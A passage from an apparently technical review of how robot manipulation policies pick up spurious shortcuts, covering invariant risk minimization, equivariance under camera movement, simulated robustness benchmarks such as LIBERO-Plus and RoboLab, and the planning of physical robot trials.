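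The choice also requires knowing which demonstration came from which kitchen. Shuffling the data together leaves only the pooled figures, 87.5% and 80%, which don't show that one of them varies between kitchens. Arjovsky and colleagues object to routine shuffling for this reason. They tested IRM on a similar problem with coloured handwritten digits, where it scored 66.9% after the colours were reversed, compared with 17.1% for pooled training.

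Real data add noise to the comparison. With 100 demonstrations per kitchen, the five-point difference between 90% and 85% is about as large as its standard error, so chance could easily produce or hide it. Position will rarely come out at exactly 80% in both kitchens. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), Kamath, Tangella and colleagues shifted the percentages in a similar three-environment problem by half a point or less. The only predictor that still met a strict version of the condition was the one that always outputs zero. A usable method has to tolerate small differences, but a more tolerant method is more likely to accept a shortcut that varies slightly between environments.

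### Unchanged behaviour when someone edits the scene

The third definition concerns the trained policy. Take two observations $x$ and $x'$ that differ only in one nuisance factor, such as the tablecloth. The policy $\pi$ should give every action the same probability in both:

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\pi(a\mid x').$$

Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) define relevant, irrelevant and spurious factors for image classifiers in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*. A factor is relevant to a task if changing it alone can change the correct answer, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant factor is spurious if, for at least one pair of images, editing it shifts the model's score for the answer by more than a set threshold. This definition describes the model's behavior, so it corresponds to a shortcut rather than a correlation in the data. A single sensitive pair among thousands is enough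 to make a factor spurious, but someone judging a robot would want to know how often editing the factor changes the robot's action, and by how much.

One example is a network that detects glasses. Editing the eyebrows, facial expression or sunlight lowered its confidence, and in some pictures reversed its answer. An image generator made the edits. Each of its internal settings controls roughly one visible property, but adding or removing glasses could also alter the shading or the nearby eyebrows. When an edit changes two properties, we can't tell which one affected the output.

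An arm that never moves also passes this test, so passing again does not show that a feature is sufficient for the task. Otherwise, the second and third definitions complement each other. Comparing environments requires no list of nuisance factors, but there must be several environments that differ in the right ways. Editing works within a single environment but covers only the factors somebody thought to edit, so a policy that ignores the tablecloth may still depend on the lamp.

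### The nuisance list depends on the task

Whether a factor belongs on the list depends on the robot's task. For picking up a cup, the background is a nuisance. In place recognition, where a robot locates itself by matching its camera image to stored images of known places, the buildings in the background are the signal, and the cars parked in front of them are a nuisance because they may be gone tomorrow. For steering down the same street, the parked cars are essential and the style of the façades does not matter. A delivery robot that uses one image encoder for both place recognition and steering has to keep information about the cars and the façades in the encoder, then filter out what each task doesn't need in the later parts of the network that serve that task.

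Context can also help when the object is hard to see. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, trained 170 image classifiers on each of two collections of pictures, in which objects from ten classes appeared on coloured backgrounds or on photographs of scenes. Each class had a usual background. One test paired sharp objects with random backgrounds. The other kept the usual background and degraded the object with blur, fog or similar effects. Classifiers that did better on one test did worse on the other, with correlations of −0.94 and −0.88 in the two collections. Training methods that aim at causal features, including IRM, improved performance with random backgrounds but reduced it with degraded objects.

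The conflict comes partly from the design of the tests. In the test with degraded objects, the background was always the usual one, so relying on it could only help. In the invented example, a robot whose view of the cup is completely blocked would do well by following the tablecloth in kitchens A and B, but would reach to the wrong side 90% of the time in the new kitchen. Context is safe to use to the extent that its relation to the correct action is stable. Ying and colleagues recommend keeping object and background information in separate parts of the representation, with a large weight on the object and a small one on the background, so that the background determines the output only in unclear cases. A robot can often also move its camera and look again, which a classifier cannot do.

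### When the camera moves

A network that discarded camera viewpoint would fail, even though viewpoint is a nuisance factor. Suppose a camera looks straight down and the cup appears 10 cm to the right of the gripper, so the correct movement in camera coordinates is (10, 0). If someone turns the camera a quarter-turn anticlockwise, as seen from behind it, the cup appears below the gripper in the image and the correct movement becomes (0, −10). A policy that still output (10, 0) would leave the gripper about 14 cm from the cup.

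The property needed here is *equivariance*, which means that the feature changes with the viewpoint in a known and consistent way. Let $g$ be a camera movement and $g\cdot x$ the image after it. The two properties are

$$\text{invariance: }\Phi(g\cdot x)=\Phi(x),\qquad \text{equivariance: }\Phi(g\cdot x)=\rho(g)\,\Phi(x),$$

where $\rho(g)$ is the corresponding change in the feature, in this case a rotation by a quarter-turn. An invariant feature is the special case in which $\rho(g)$ changes nothing.

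Some policies output movements in coordinates fixed to the robot's base. The correct numbers stay the same when the camera turns, but the network still needs the camera's orientation to compute them from the image. The second definition leads to the same conclusion. The cup's position in the image relates differently to the correct movement under each camera, so it is stable when combined with the camera's orientation but not by itself. An edit test that moves the camera should therefore compare movements in the room rather than the raw numbers in camera coordinates.

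### Too few environments, or too little variation

Comparing environments can expose a spurious correlation only if the correlation varies between them. If colour had been right 90% of the time in kitchen B as well as in kitchen A, it would have counted as stable and scored better than position under the IRM objective. More demonstrations from the same two kitchens would not have helped.

A less obvious gap is that the condition compares only feature values that occur in more than one environment, so a feature that shares no values across environments passes automatically. Suppose that each camera in the two-bag experiment, with its own bag, counts as one environment. The camera view never takes the same value in both, so it passes just as the instruction does. The same is true of every table and viewpoint in Open X-Embodiment that only one laboratory used. Applying IRM with the sub-datasets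 as environments would therefore miss the cues that identify a sub-dataset.

The number of environments also matters. Rosenfeld and colleagues studied a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the answer and $d_e$ others have one that changes with the environment. In the linear case, even with unlimited data, IRM finds the right predictor only if there are more than $d_e$ environments. Otherwise, some predictor that relies on the changing features meets the condition and has a lower training error than the right one.

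An example with two nuisance factors and two kitchens shows why. Suppose tablecloth shade and lamp brightness are both measured on a scale, each with random variation of the same size. In kitchen A, shade averages +2 for "left" and −2 for "right", while brightness averages +1 and −1. In kitchen B, shade averages +1 and −1, and brightness +2 and −2. Each factor alone fails because its relation to the correct side changes between kitchens. Their sum passes, since it averages +3 for "left" and −3 for "right" in both. It would fail if we added a third kitchen where both factors average +2 and −2, because the sum there averages +4 and −4. Under this model, the 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment that Xing and colleagues measured could rule out at most 26 independent nuisance directions, even if the sub-datasets overlapped fully, and camera images probably contain many more.

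For non-linear features, the same paper has a more pessimistic result. It constructs a predictor that behaves like the ideal one on almost all the training data, but like an ordinary predictor trained on pooled data in environments far enough from the training ones. If the spurious correlations are reversed there, its predictions are nearly always wrong. The practical IRM objective gives this predictor nearly the same score as the ideal one. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a predictor, but its existence means that a low score on the objective doesn't guarantee good predictions in new environments.

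Kamath and colleagues asked when a relation that holds in the training environments must also hold in unseen ones. If the environments vary analytically (very smoothly) with some parameter, almost any two of them suffice for the exact condition, at least when the inputs and outputs take finitely many values. If they vary only continuously, even infinitely many training environments may not suffice, because the family's behaviour can change outside the range they cover. A gradually dimming lamp might produce analytic variation, but a camera that switches to infrared below a certain brightness would not.

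### The practical formula and the cost of searching

Solving the IRM problem exactly is difficult, so Arjovsky and colleagues trained networks with a simplified version:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself, and $w$ is a dummy factor fixed at 1. The gradient measures whether scaling all predictions slightly up or down would reduce the error in environment $e$. If it would, a different $w$ would fit that environment better, and the formula adds a penalty weighted by $\lambda$.

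The simplified condition checks only for a better scale, which is weaker than checking for any better use of the feature, and Kamath and colleagues show that the difference can matter. In the kitchen example, if position is right 90% of the time and colour is right 80% and 75% of the time in the two training kitchens, the exact condition leads to a predictor that uses position alone. The simplified condition, at its strictest, leads to one that depends on colour even more than pooled training does. In a kitchen where colour is right 10% of the time, its squared-error loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for pooled training and 0.18 for position alone. All three predictors still indicate the same side, so a classifier would lose only calibrated confidence. A policy that outputs how far to move would suffer, because its output when position and colour disagree would be 0.29 instead of the 0.80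 that position alone gives.

For predictors that treat left and right alike, the equations have this unwanted solution only when position gives the correct answer in more than about 85% of cases, so it does not arise in the original kitchens. In trials with neural networks, the simplified IRM did about as well as pooled training on such a problem.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, quantify how much the environments have to differ. They assume Gaussian variables and linear relations, with $k$ stable dimensions out of $d$. Their diversity measure $\gamma$ is, roughly, the largest difference between environments in the average value of a spurious feature, given the stable ones. When the environments differ only in how the spurious features follow the correct answer, and $\gamma$ is zero, no amount of data identifies the stable features.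 Otherwise the number of examples needed from each of $|\mathcal{E}|$ environments is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}.$$

Halving the diversity quadruples the amount of data required. Doubling the number of environments halves the examples needed from each but leaves the total unchanged, so by this formula, adding environments reduces the total only if they add diversity. The formula also applies only if the environments vary in every spurious direction, which requires at least $d-k+1$ environments, the same threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found.

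The paper's main result is a set of constructed problems in which the data identify the stable feature and an exhaustive search would find it, but no efficient algorithm can if a certain related search problem is hard. The researchers assume this hardness rather than derive it from established results, and the problems are worst cases. For a robot designer, the result suggests that the data may identify the stable feature even when training for stability fails. In the group's synthetic tests, exhaustive search reached a given accuracy with up to 27 times fewer samples than the best efficient method.

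Zhou and colleagues also propose a simple diagnostic: the difference between a feature's highest and lowest correlation with the correct answer across the training environments. In the invented example, this range is 0 for position and 0.1 for colour. The range for colour is only a small sign of the later drop in its correlation, from 0.7 or 0.8 in training to −0.8 in the new kitchen. They summarise the ranges by their median, but the full list is more informative because a median would hide one varying shortcut among many steady features. On real photographs, a higher median went with better accuracy in the hardest groups. But the researchers raised diversity in those tests by weakening the bias, which would have helped any method.

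### A checklist

Someone who claims that a policy relies on a stable feature should be able to answer for five things.

1. *Sufficiency.* The feature allows the success rate that the task demands, in each environment separately. An average over environments can hide one in which the feature is useless.
2. *Stability across environments.* The same value of the feature implies the same correct action in all of them. The environments must share some values of the suspected cues and differ in how those cues go with the task, or the comparison is empty.
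3. *Use by the policy.* A network can compute the cup's position and still act on the tablecloth. Edits and swap tests show which of them changes the movement. An accurate readout of the position from the network's internal values does not.
4. *Effect in closed-loop control.* The dashboard brake light has the same relation to braking in every car and street that a human drove through, so comparing recordings would never exclude it. Only the policy's own runs break that relation, so they have to count as a further environment.
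5. *Environments kept out of model selection.* Kamath and colleagues point out that, in the coloured-digit experiment, the settings for IRM were the ones that did best when the test environment was included. When they repeated a version of the experiment and chose by the training environments alone, the selected model had a higher test error than one that always outputs zero. A kitchen that helped to decide which policy to keep can no longer serve as evidence about new kitchens.

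## Testing for shortcuts in simulation

In a simulator, an engineer can replace the tablecloth, leave the rest of the scene unchanged, and easily repeat the trial hundreds of times. Much of the detailed evidence on which changes a trained policy tolerates comes from such tests. The results need careful interpretation, because a policy can fail after a change for reasons other than a shortcut, and it can succeed while still relying on one.

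### Changing one factor at a time

The tester measures the trained policy's success rate in unchanged scenes, then changes one factor, such as the lighting, and repeats the same tasks without retraining the policy. The starting arrangements and the automatic check for success also stay the same. Apart from chance variation, any difference in success comes from the changed factor. Repeating the test with changes of different sizes shows whether success declines gradually or disappears after even a slight change. The tester can then change two factors at once to see whether a policy that succeeds under each change alone also succeeds under both.

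Most such tests use values that were absent from the training data, such as a new wood grain on the table, whereas a swap test combines familiar values in a new way. If success falls on the new table, the policy is sensitive to the table's look, but it may not have used the table to choose the task. The unfamiliar pixels may instead have disrupted its estimate of where the object is. If the robot carries out the other task in a swap test, there is much less doubt that the policy used the cue to choose the task. But a swap test requires somebody to know which cue went with which task, and the cue must have had at least two values in training. If every demonstration came from one camera position, the policy may depend entirely on that position. A swap test can't detect this because there is no second position to swap in, but moving the camera would reveal it.

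A policy can also pass a one-factor test and fail a swap test. Suppose task A always used a blue cloth in training and task B always used a white one. On a green cloth, the policy might rely on the instruction and succeed, but on a blue cloth it might still do task A when instructed to do task B.

Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) found something similar on a physical arm in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They trained policies on pairs of an object and a movement, such as rotating a carrot and moving a banana back, with 16 demonstrations of each pair. They then tested the policies with instructions that swapped the movements between objects. Each run earned up to three points, for handling the right object, making the right movement and completing the task. π0.5, the successor of π0, scored 95.8% on the trained pairs and 38.2% on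 the swapped ones. It usually went to the right object but made the movement paired with that object in training. Other versions of π0.5 have some of the best scores on the one-factor tests described below.

### LIBERO-Plus

Researchers had already varied single factors automatically. COLOSSEUM, a 2024 suite built on RLBench's simulated tasks, changed the object layout, background, lighting and camera. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to seven factors and to the 40 tasks of LIBERO, which many groups use to compare VLAs.

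The researchers moved the fixed camera up to twice as far away, shifted it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees. They altered the arm's starting joint angles, had a language model rewrite the instructions, and changed the colour, direction, highlights and shadows of the light. They took new wall and table textures from a collection of 950. They simulated sensor noise by blurring the images or adding fog, and changed the layout by adding objects that the policy had not seen or moving the target object. These changes produced 14,000 variants. The researchers then removed those that all or most of their baseline models solved, rebalanced the rest and kept 10,030, so the benchmark is harder than a random sample of such changes would be.

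The group tested ten models. OpenVLA is a VLA with about seven billion parameters, and OpenVLA-OFT is a version of it that outputs continuous movements several steps at a time. One variant of OpenVLA-OFT has no wrist camera, and another learned all four groups of LIBERO tasks jointly. RIPT-VLA adds reinforcement learning to OpenVLA-OFT, and π0-FAST is a version of π0 that represents movements in compressed form. The remaining models are π0, NORA, WorldVLA and UniVLA.

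The table gives success rates in per cent from the paper's comparison with unchanged scenes. A second table in the paper covers the final set of variants, and its figures usually differ from these by a few percentage points and occasionally by more than ten.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Noise | Light | Layout | Instruction | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 19.3 | 4.4 | 31.6 | 26.8 | 25.3 |
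| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 76.7 | 85.8 | 77.1 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 51.4 | 68.2 | 72.3 | 73.2 | 92.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, joint training | 97.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 | 73.2 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 70.4 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 75.8 | 73.0 | 70.3 | 63.3 | 67.7 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 17.6 | 31.0 | 63.9 | 67.0 | 50.5 |
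| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 12.2 | 29.4 | 39.4 | 44.2 | 14.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 25.3 | 59.1 | 34.3 | 71.8 | 80.0 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 73.8 | 87.9 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 90.4 |

OpenVLA-OFT fell only 4.7 points from 97.1% when the background changed, but it fell 37.4 points with camera changes and 59.9 with new starting poses. Averaged over the ten models, the losses were about 62 points for the camera, 60 for the starting pose, 40 for noise, 30 each for light and layout, 25 for the instruction and 23 for the background. Some weaker models were much more sensitive to the background, including WorldVLA, which lost 64.6 points when it changed.

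Losses from changes in wallpaper or lighting are clearer evidence of shortcuts than the larger losses from changes in camera position or the arm's starting pose. The correct movement stays the same when the wallpaper or lighting changes, so a policy that uses stable features should perform almost as well as before. When the camera moves, the policy must compute the same movement from a different picture, and when the arm starts elsewhere or the target has moved, the movement itself must change. A policy that fails from a new starting pose may have no shortcut, only too few demonstrations from other poses. Fei and colleagues also call their changes modest, which is hard to accept for a camera that has moved 75 degrees around the table.

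The camera test is easier for policies with a wrist camera, because it moves only the fixed camera and leaves them one familiar view. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of these trials with a wrist camera and in 16.8% without one.

### Removing the instruction, moving the target, covering the cameras

Rewriting the instructions reduced the stronger models' success surprisingly little, which could mean that they processed the new wording correctly or that the wording had little effect on their actions. To find out which, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction. Its success hardly changed on the tasks that differ in which object the robot should fetch, and dropped significantly only on the long tasks with several steps. The image alone was evidently enough to identify most of the tasks.

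They also left the scene unchanged and changed the object named in the instruction, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success dropped nearly to zero. In the recorded runs, the arm usually fetched the original object, such as the alphabet soup when the instruction asked for butter. This is close to a swap test, since it pairs a familiar scene with an instruction for another object. It is the study's strongest evidence of a shortcut, and the same models looked robust when the researchers only rephrased the instruction.

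The layout score combines two changes with different effects. For π0, π0-FAST, RIPT-VLA, UniVLA and WorldVLA, adding unfamiliar objects reduced success only slightly, but moving the target reduced it sharply. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had memorised where the target usually stands. The drop in success alone does not prove this, because a policy could locate the target correctly and still lack training in reaching its new position. Watching where the arm goes would distinguish the two explanations.

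In the last of these tests, the researchers replaced camera images with black frames. When every camera was black, the success rate fell to nearly zero. When only the fixed camera was black, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials. The wrist camera's close-up view changes less under different lighting, which helps to explain why lighting changes hurt such models so little. A policy that replayed a memorised movement without using the images would still have succeeded with every camera black, so the images must at least help to select or guide the movement. However, black frames are a very unusual input and could disrupt a policy in other ways.

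### Two changes at once

A robot in a new kitchen encounters new light, new textures and a new layout together. Fei and colleagues therefore ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times for each of six factors and each pair of them, leaving out the instruction because its scores seemed deceptive. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate in unchanged scenes, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one change, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. Their measure is the covariance of the two changes among the successful runs, which simplifies to

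$$\Delta=\frac{s_{00}\,s_{11}-s_{10}\,s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2}.$$

$\Delta$ is zero when the effects multiply. In the table, OpenVLA-OFT keeps 79% of its original success under noise and 79% under layout changes. If the effects multiply, it should keep about 63% under both together, which is a success rate of 61%. If the measured rate were 50%, $\Delta$ would be about −0.012. A small $\Delta$ can therefore correspond to a success rate ten or more percentage points below the expected one.

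The gaps the group found were consistently negative, meaning that two changes at once lowered performance more than their separate effects would suggest. Scores from tests that change one factor at a time therefore overestimate performance in a room where several things differ.

### Absent objects and nonsense commands

LIBERO hid these weaknesses because its test tasks are almost identical to its training tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that they differ only in the objects' starting positions, by amounts too small to see. A policy that has memorised the training scenes can therefore score above 90%. The group tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with changes to the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings, running each task 50 times.

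Success fell to nearly zero when the positions changed or the task was slightly different, even if the new task used only familiar components. One exception was π0.5, which succeeded 38% of the time under position changes in the group of tasks that differ in their goal, where OpenVLA and π0 scored zero. Changes in appearance, wording and surroundings had more varied effects, so the drop to 0.0% in the paper's summary does not apply to every kind of change.

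The recorded runs help show whether the robot had memorised object positions. When Zhou and colleagues displaced the object, the arm moved towards the object's usual place. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle normally stood, and when they put a can of soup there, it picked up the soup. Replacing the instruction with random letters left the movement almost unchanged. Zhou and colleagues present these runs as illustrations and don't say how often each behaviour occurred, but the runs show where the robot went when it failed, which a success rate cannot show.

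The position results in LIBERO-PRO look much worse than the layout scores in LIBERO-Plus, where π0 still reached 70.4%. Much of the difference probably arises because many layout variants in LIBERO-Plus only add objects, which most policies tolerate. In LIBERO-PRO, OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 of the paper's units, while π0.5 kept some success up to about 0.4. Whether a policy counts as robust to position therefore depends heavily on the distance tested.

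### Faults along the whole control loop

Robots can fail because of wrong joint readings or delayed commands as well as changes in the scene. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven policies with 22 disturbances of vision, language, the robot's sense of its own position, its actions and its surroundings. They applied each disturbance at three strengths to 40 tasks with five random starting conditions, which gave 13,200 disturbed runs per policy, plus 200 undisturbed runs with the same tasks and starts.

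The strengths are defined by physical settings, such as the width of a blur in pixels. This is an advantage over the five difficulty levels of LIBERO-Plus, which depend on how many of four selected models solved a variant. Success for those four models therefore has to fall from the easiest level to the hardest.

All seven policies lost between 34 and 45 percentage points. π0.5 did best, falling from 97.0% to 62.7%. Covering part of the image was the most harmful disturbance on average, followed by false readings of the gripper's position. Late commands harmed every policy. False gripper readings and late commands are not visual cues, so they could still harm a policy with perfectly stable visual features.

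The strength of disturbance needed to make a policy fail varied. π0.5 kept 67.0% of its undisturbed success under mild motion blur, 35.6% under medium blur and 0.5% under the strongest blur. Adding just one irrelevant clause to the instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success to 0.5% of its normal level, even though the original instruction was still there. AVA-VLA failed in the same way, while the other five policies kept about 60 to 73% of their normal success.

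OpenVLA-OFT's failure complicates the claim that it ignores language. An empty instruction had hardly affected it on some LIBERO tasks, and most rewordings had little effect, but the text still reaches the network and can disturb its output. A policy can be sensitive to the form of an instruction without being sensitive to its meaning. The two studies may also have used different versions of the model, since its success rate without disturbances was 97.1% in one and 92.5% in the other.

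### Scores in 2026

Newer policies do much better on LIBERO-Plus than those in the original study. π0.5 reaches 84.6% in the comparison by Tsagkas and colleagues and 85.7% in that of *ΔWAM* (2026). *ΔWAM* also introduces a policy that learns to predict future video, and claims 87.8% for it. This policy is still weaker when the camera changes (60.9%) or the layout changes (58.4%). On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a similar benchmark for two-armed robots, it scored 91.3% for layout changes but only 19.1% for camera changes, so the camera is the more persistent problem.

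The total of 87.8% does not match the scores for the seven factors. According to *ΔWAM*, the total pools all test runs, but weighting its seven scores by the number of variants in LIBERO-Plus gives about 82.8%, and an unweighted average gives 83.4%. The same weighting reproduces π0.5's total to within 0.1 percentage points. Unless the factor scores contain an error, π0.5 is still ahead.

Scores for a model of the same name can also vary widely. *ΔWAM* lists π0 twice, with an older total of 53.6% and a total of 69.4% from a new run. Success under camera changes rose from 13.8% to 61.0%. A two-point difference between models from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one is more robust.

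### How a good score can mislead

In LIBERO and its successors, training and test images come from the same simulator. New textures and camera angles change the scene but not how the simulator renders edges, shadows and surfaces. A policy may rely on these rendering details and still do well in every variant. NVIDIA, which developed the RoboLab benchmark discussed below, objects that success in such a test may show only that the model memorised the set-up.

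A related problem arises when developers train on the kinds of change that the test contains. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful runs with varied cameras, light, textures, noise, wording and added objects, and used them to fine-tune the jointly trained OpenVLA-OFT. Its total on the final set rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but the training views differed from the test views by only five degrees. Success under changes of starting pose, which the new data did not include, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The fine-tuning is useful for anyone who expects the changes it covered, but it did not give the policy the general ability to cope with unfamiliar conditions that the total score alone might suggest.

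Averages can also hide a factor on which a policy fails almost completely. One policy built by Tsagkas and colleagues has an overall success rate of 69.7% on LIBERO-Plus, slightly higher than RIPT-VLA's 68.4%, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the policy also received the objects' true outlines from the simulator. Under camera changes, it succeeds only 9.8% of the time, compared with 55.2% for RIPT-VLA. It had learned to turn an object's position in the image directly into a movement, which works only from the training viewpoint. The policy would be a poor choice for a robot whose camera will be mounted differently.

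The more disturbances an overall score covers, the more easily it hides failure on one of them. In LIBERO-MOR, complete failure on one of 22 disturbances removes less than 5% of the maximum score. OpenVLA-OFT's performance collapses when clauses are added to the instructions, but its overall score is only about three points lower than if it had handled them as well as the other language disturbances. The overall score also depends on how many disturbances of each kind the designers chose. Ten of the 22 affect vision and two affect the surroundings, a mix that may not match the problems in a particular factory or home.

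The size of a drop in success rate depends on the policy's initial rate. OTTER, a much smaller policy that keeps its image-and-text model frozen, succeeded in 71.2% of unchanged LIBERO tasks and in 63.8% with image noise, a drop of 7.4 points. π0.5 dropped by 10.2 points, from 96.9% to 86.7%. With noise, π0.5's success rate was still 22.9 points higher than OTTER's, although OTTER looks more robust if one compares only the drops.

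| Policy and test | Unchanged | Changed | Drop in points | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, noise in LIBERO-Plus | 96.9% | 86.7% | 10.2 | 89% |
| OTTER, noise in LIBERO-Plus | 71.2% | 63.8% | 7.4 | 90% |
| AVA-VLA, all of LIBERO-MOR | 95.0% | 49.7% | 45.3 | 52% |
| UniVLA, all of LIBERO-MOR | 79.0% | 39.7% | 39.3 | 50% |

Dividing the success rate after a change by the rate before it corrects for the starting level but doesn't show how often a policy succeeds. By this ratio, OTTER and π0.5 look equally good, and a useless policy that succeeds in 2% of trials under all conditions would keep 100% of its success. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both success rates together with the drop and the ratio. Matching each run before the change with the same run after it can also show whether individual outcomes changed. If 80 of 100 trials succeed both before and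 after, the same 80 may have succeeded each time, or 15 successes may have become failures while 15 failures became successes.

### RoboLab: training on real images, testing on simulated ones

One remedy for the shared simulator is to train on real recordings and use simulation only for the test. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) did this with 120 tabletop tasks and five policies fine-tuned on the diverse real-world dataset DROID. π0.5 completed 28.0% of the trials, π0-FAST 15.5%, and the others 7.2% or less. π0.5's rate fell to 15.3% when the instructions were vague. These rates are far below the 97% on LIBERO, but the tasks differ as well as the images, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of a shared simulator alone. Some of the failures may also occur only because simulated images differ from the photographs used in training.

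The group changed one factor at a time in two simple tasks, putting a banana, or a banana and a cube, in a bowl. π0.5 succeeded in 90 to 100% of trials under different lighting, 85.0% with new backgrounds and 87.5% with new table textures. It succeeded in 85.0% when the external camera was moved, but only 60.0% when the wrist camera was moved. Moving the wrist camera also hurt the other models more than moving the external camera did. π0-FAST succeeded in 25% of trials, compared with 45%, and π0 in 10%, compared with 50%. The policies thus depend on the wrist camera, which stayed in place in LIBERO-Plus and protected policies there.

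Yang and colleagues describe the models as robust to lighting and report that new textures degrade performance by less than 5%. The lighting claim fits π0.5 better than the other models. π0 never succeeded with strong shadows, though its success rate in dim light was 70%. The results table has no row for the unchanged scene in these two tasks, so readers cannot use it to calculate the drops.

To see how far each camera could move, the researchers placed it at random and estimated how common each displacement was among successful runs. If all displacements are equally likely beforehand, this frequency is proportional to the success rate at each displacement. The successes clustered tightly around the original position for the wrist camera and were more spread out for the external camera.

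RoboLab also logs events during a run, such as grasping the wrong object. In one task, the robot put all the plastic bottles in a bin as instructed but also added an orange, and the run still passed the success check. A shortcut could produce this kind of error without lowering the success rate.

### Do simulated scores predict physical ones?

SIMPLER, the simulator used for the spoon and the Coke can, was the first to show that simulation could serve this purpose for manipulation. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that SIMPLER's scores no longer agree closely with physical ones for recent generalist policies. Its photographic backgrounds also work only with a stationary camera, and most of the newer policies use a wrist camera.

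PolaRiS starts from a two- to five-minute video of a real room. Software reconstructs the room as many small coloured discs, which reproduce its appearance from any angle, and derives solid surfaces from them for the physics simulation. A separate model generates the objects from a few photographs. To adapt a policy to the simulation's appearance, PolaRiS can also fine-tune it briefly on simulated demonstrations from other scenes and tasks. This makes the simulated results agree better with physical tests, but the policy tested in simulation then differs slightly from the one on the robot.

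Jain and colleagues measure agreement in two ways. The Pearson correlation $r$ is 1 when the simulated scores lie exactly on a rising straight line against the physical ones. The other measure concerns pairs of policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. With $R_i$ as the physical success rate of policy $i$ out of $N$, and $R_{S,i}$ as its simulated rate, it is

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf 1\big[(R_{S,i}<R_{S,j})\ne(R_i<R_j)\big].$$

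The bracket counts only wrongly ordered pairs, and each policy contributes the largest physical difference among the pairs that include it. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 50% of physical trials, and in 40%, 20% and 25% of simulated ones. The simulator reverses the last two, which differ by 10 points in physical trials, so each contributes 10 points and the first contributes none. The average is 6.7. The correlation is still 0.84, although every simulated rate is half the physical rate or less. A high correlation supports using simulation to compare policies, but it doesn't mean that simulated success rates match physical ones.

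PolaRiS reached an average correlation of 0.9 with physical tests in matching scenes, and 0.98 with RoboArena, a benchmark in which many laboratories test policies on physical robots. RoboLab ranked four policies in the same order as RoboArena, but the scores had a correlation of only 0.68. With four policies, a random order would match once in 24 attempts on average, and a correlation of 0.68 could easily arise by chance. RoboArena's ratings are also based on comparisons between policies instead of success rates, so their relationship to RoboLab's scores need not be linear.

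A simulator can match real robots on overall scores without matching them on individual factors. For example, it might rank two policies correctly while exaggerating the effect of shadows on both. SIMPLER reproduced the effects of scene changes, but for older policies. Yang and colleagues leave agreement on individual tasks to future work, and LIBERO-Plus used no physical robots. A 4.7-point loss from new textures in LIBERO-Plus is therefore only weak evidence of how a new tablecloth would affect the same policy on a real robot.

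## Testing on physical robots

Trials on a physical robot are slow because somebody has to put the objects back after each one. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that researchers typically run only 10 to 60 trials per setting. With so few trials, a tester can mistake a lucky streak or a change in daylight for the effect of a new tablecloth, and so has to plan the comparison carefully.

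### From the intended site to a list of trials

Suppose a robot will move mugs from an office kitchen counter into a rack. The tester first lists what will vary in that kitchen without changing the task, such as the light, the mat on the counter, the other objects and the angle of the camera after someone bumps it. For each factor, the tester then chooses levels that will occur there, and perhaps a more extreme one. The tester should state the level with each result, since a policy may tolerate a small change but not a larger one.

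Changing four factors one at a time, with two altered levels each, gives nine conditions including the unchanged scene, or 180 trials at 20 per condition. Testing every combination would take 81 conditions and 1,620 trials. Changes can compound each other's effects, as they did in LIBERO-Plus, so a few combinations that will often occur at the site, such as evening light on a crowded counter, are worth adding. If the tester knows which cues accompanied which task in training, the list should also include a swap test.

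The instruction, the mug and the success rule stay the same in all conditions. The scene must also make the wrong task possible. If the policy has learned to fetch a glass whenever the mat is blue, but there is no glass on the counter, the arm may only hesitate, and the tester would miss the shortcut.

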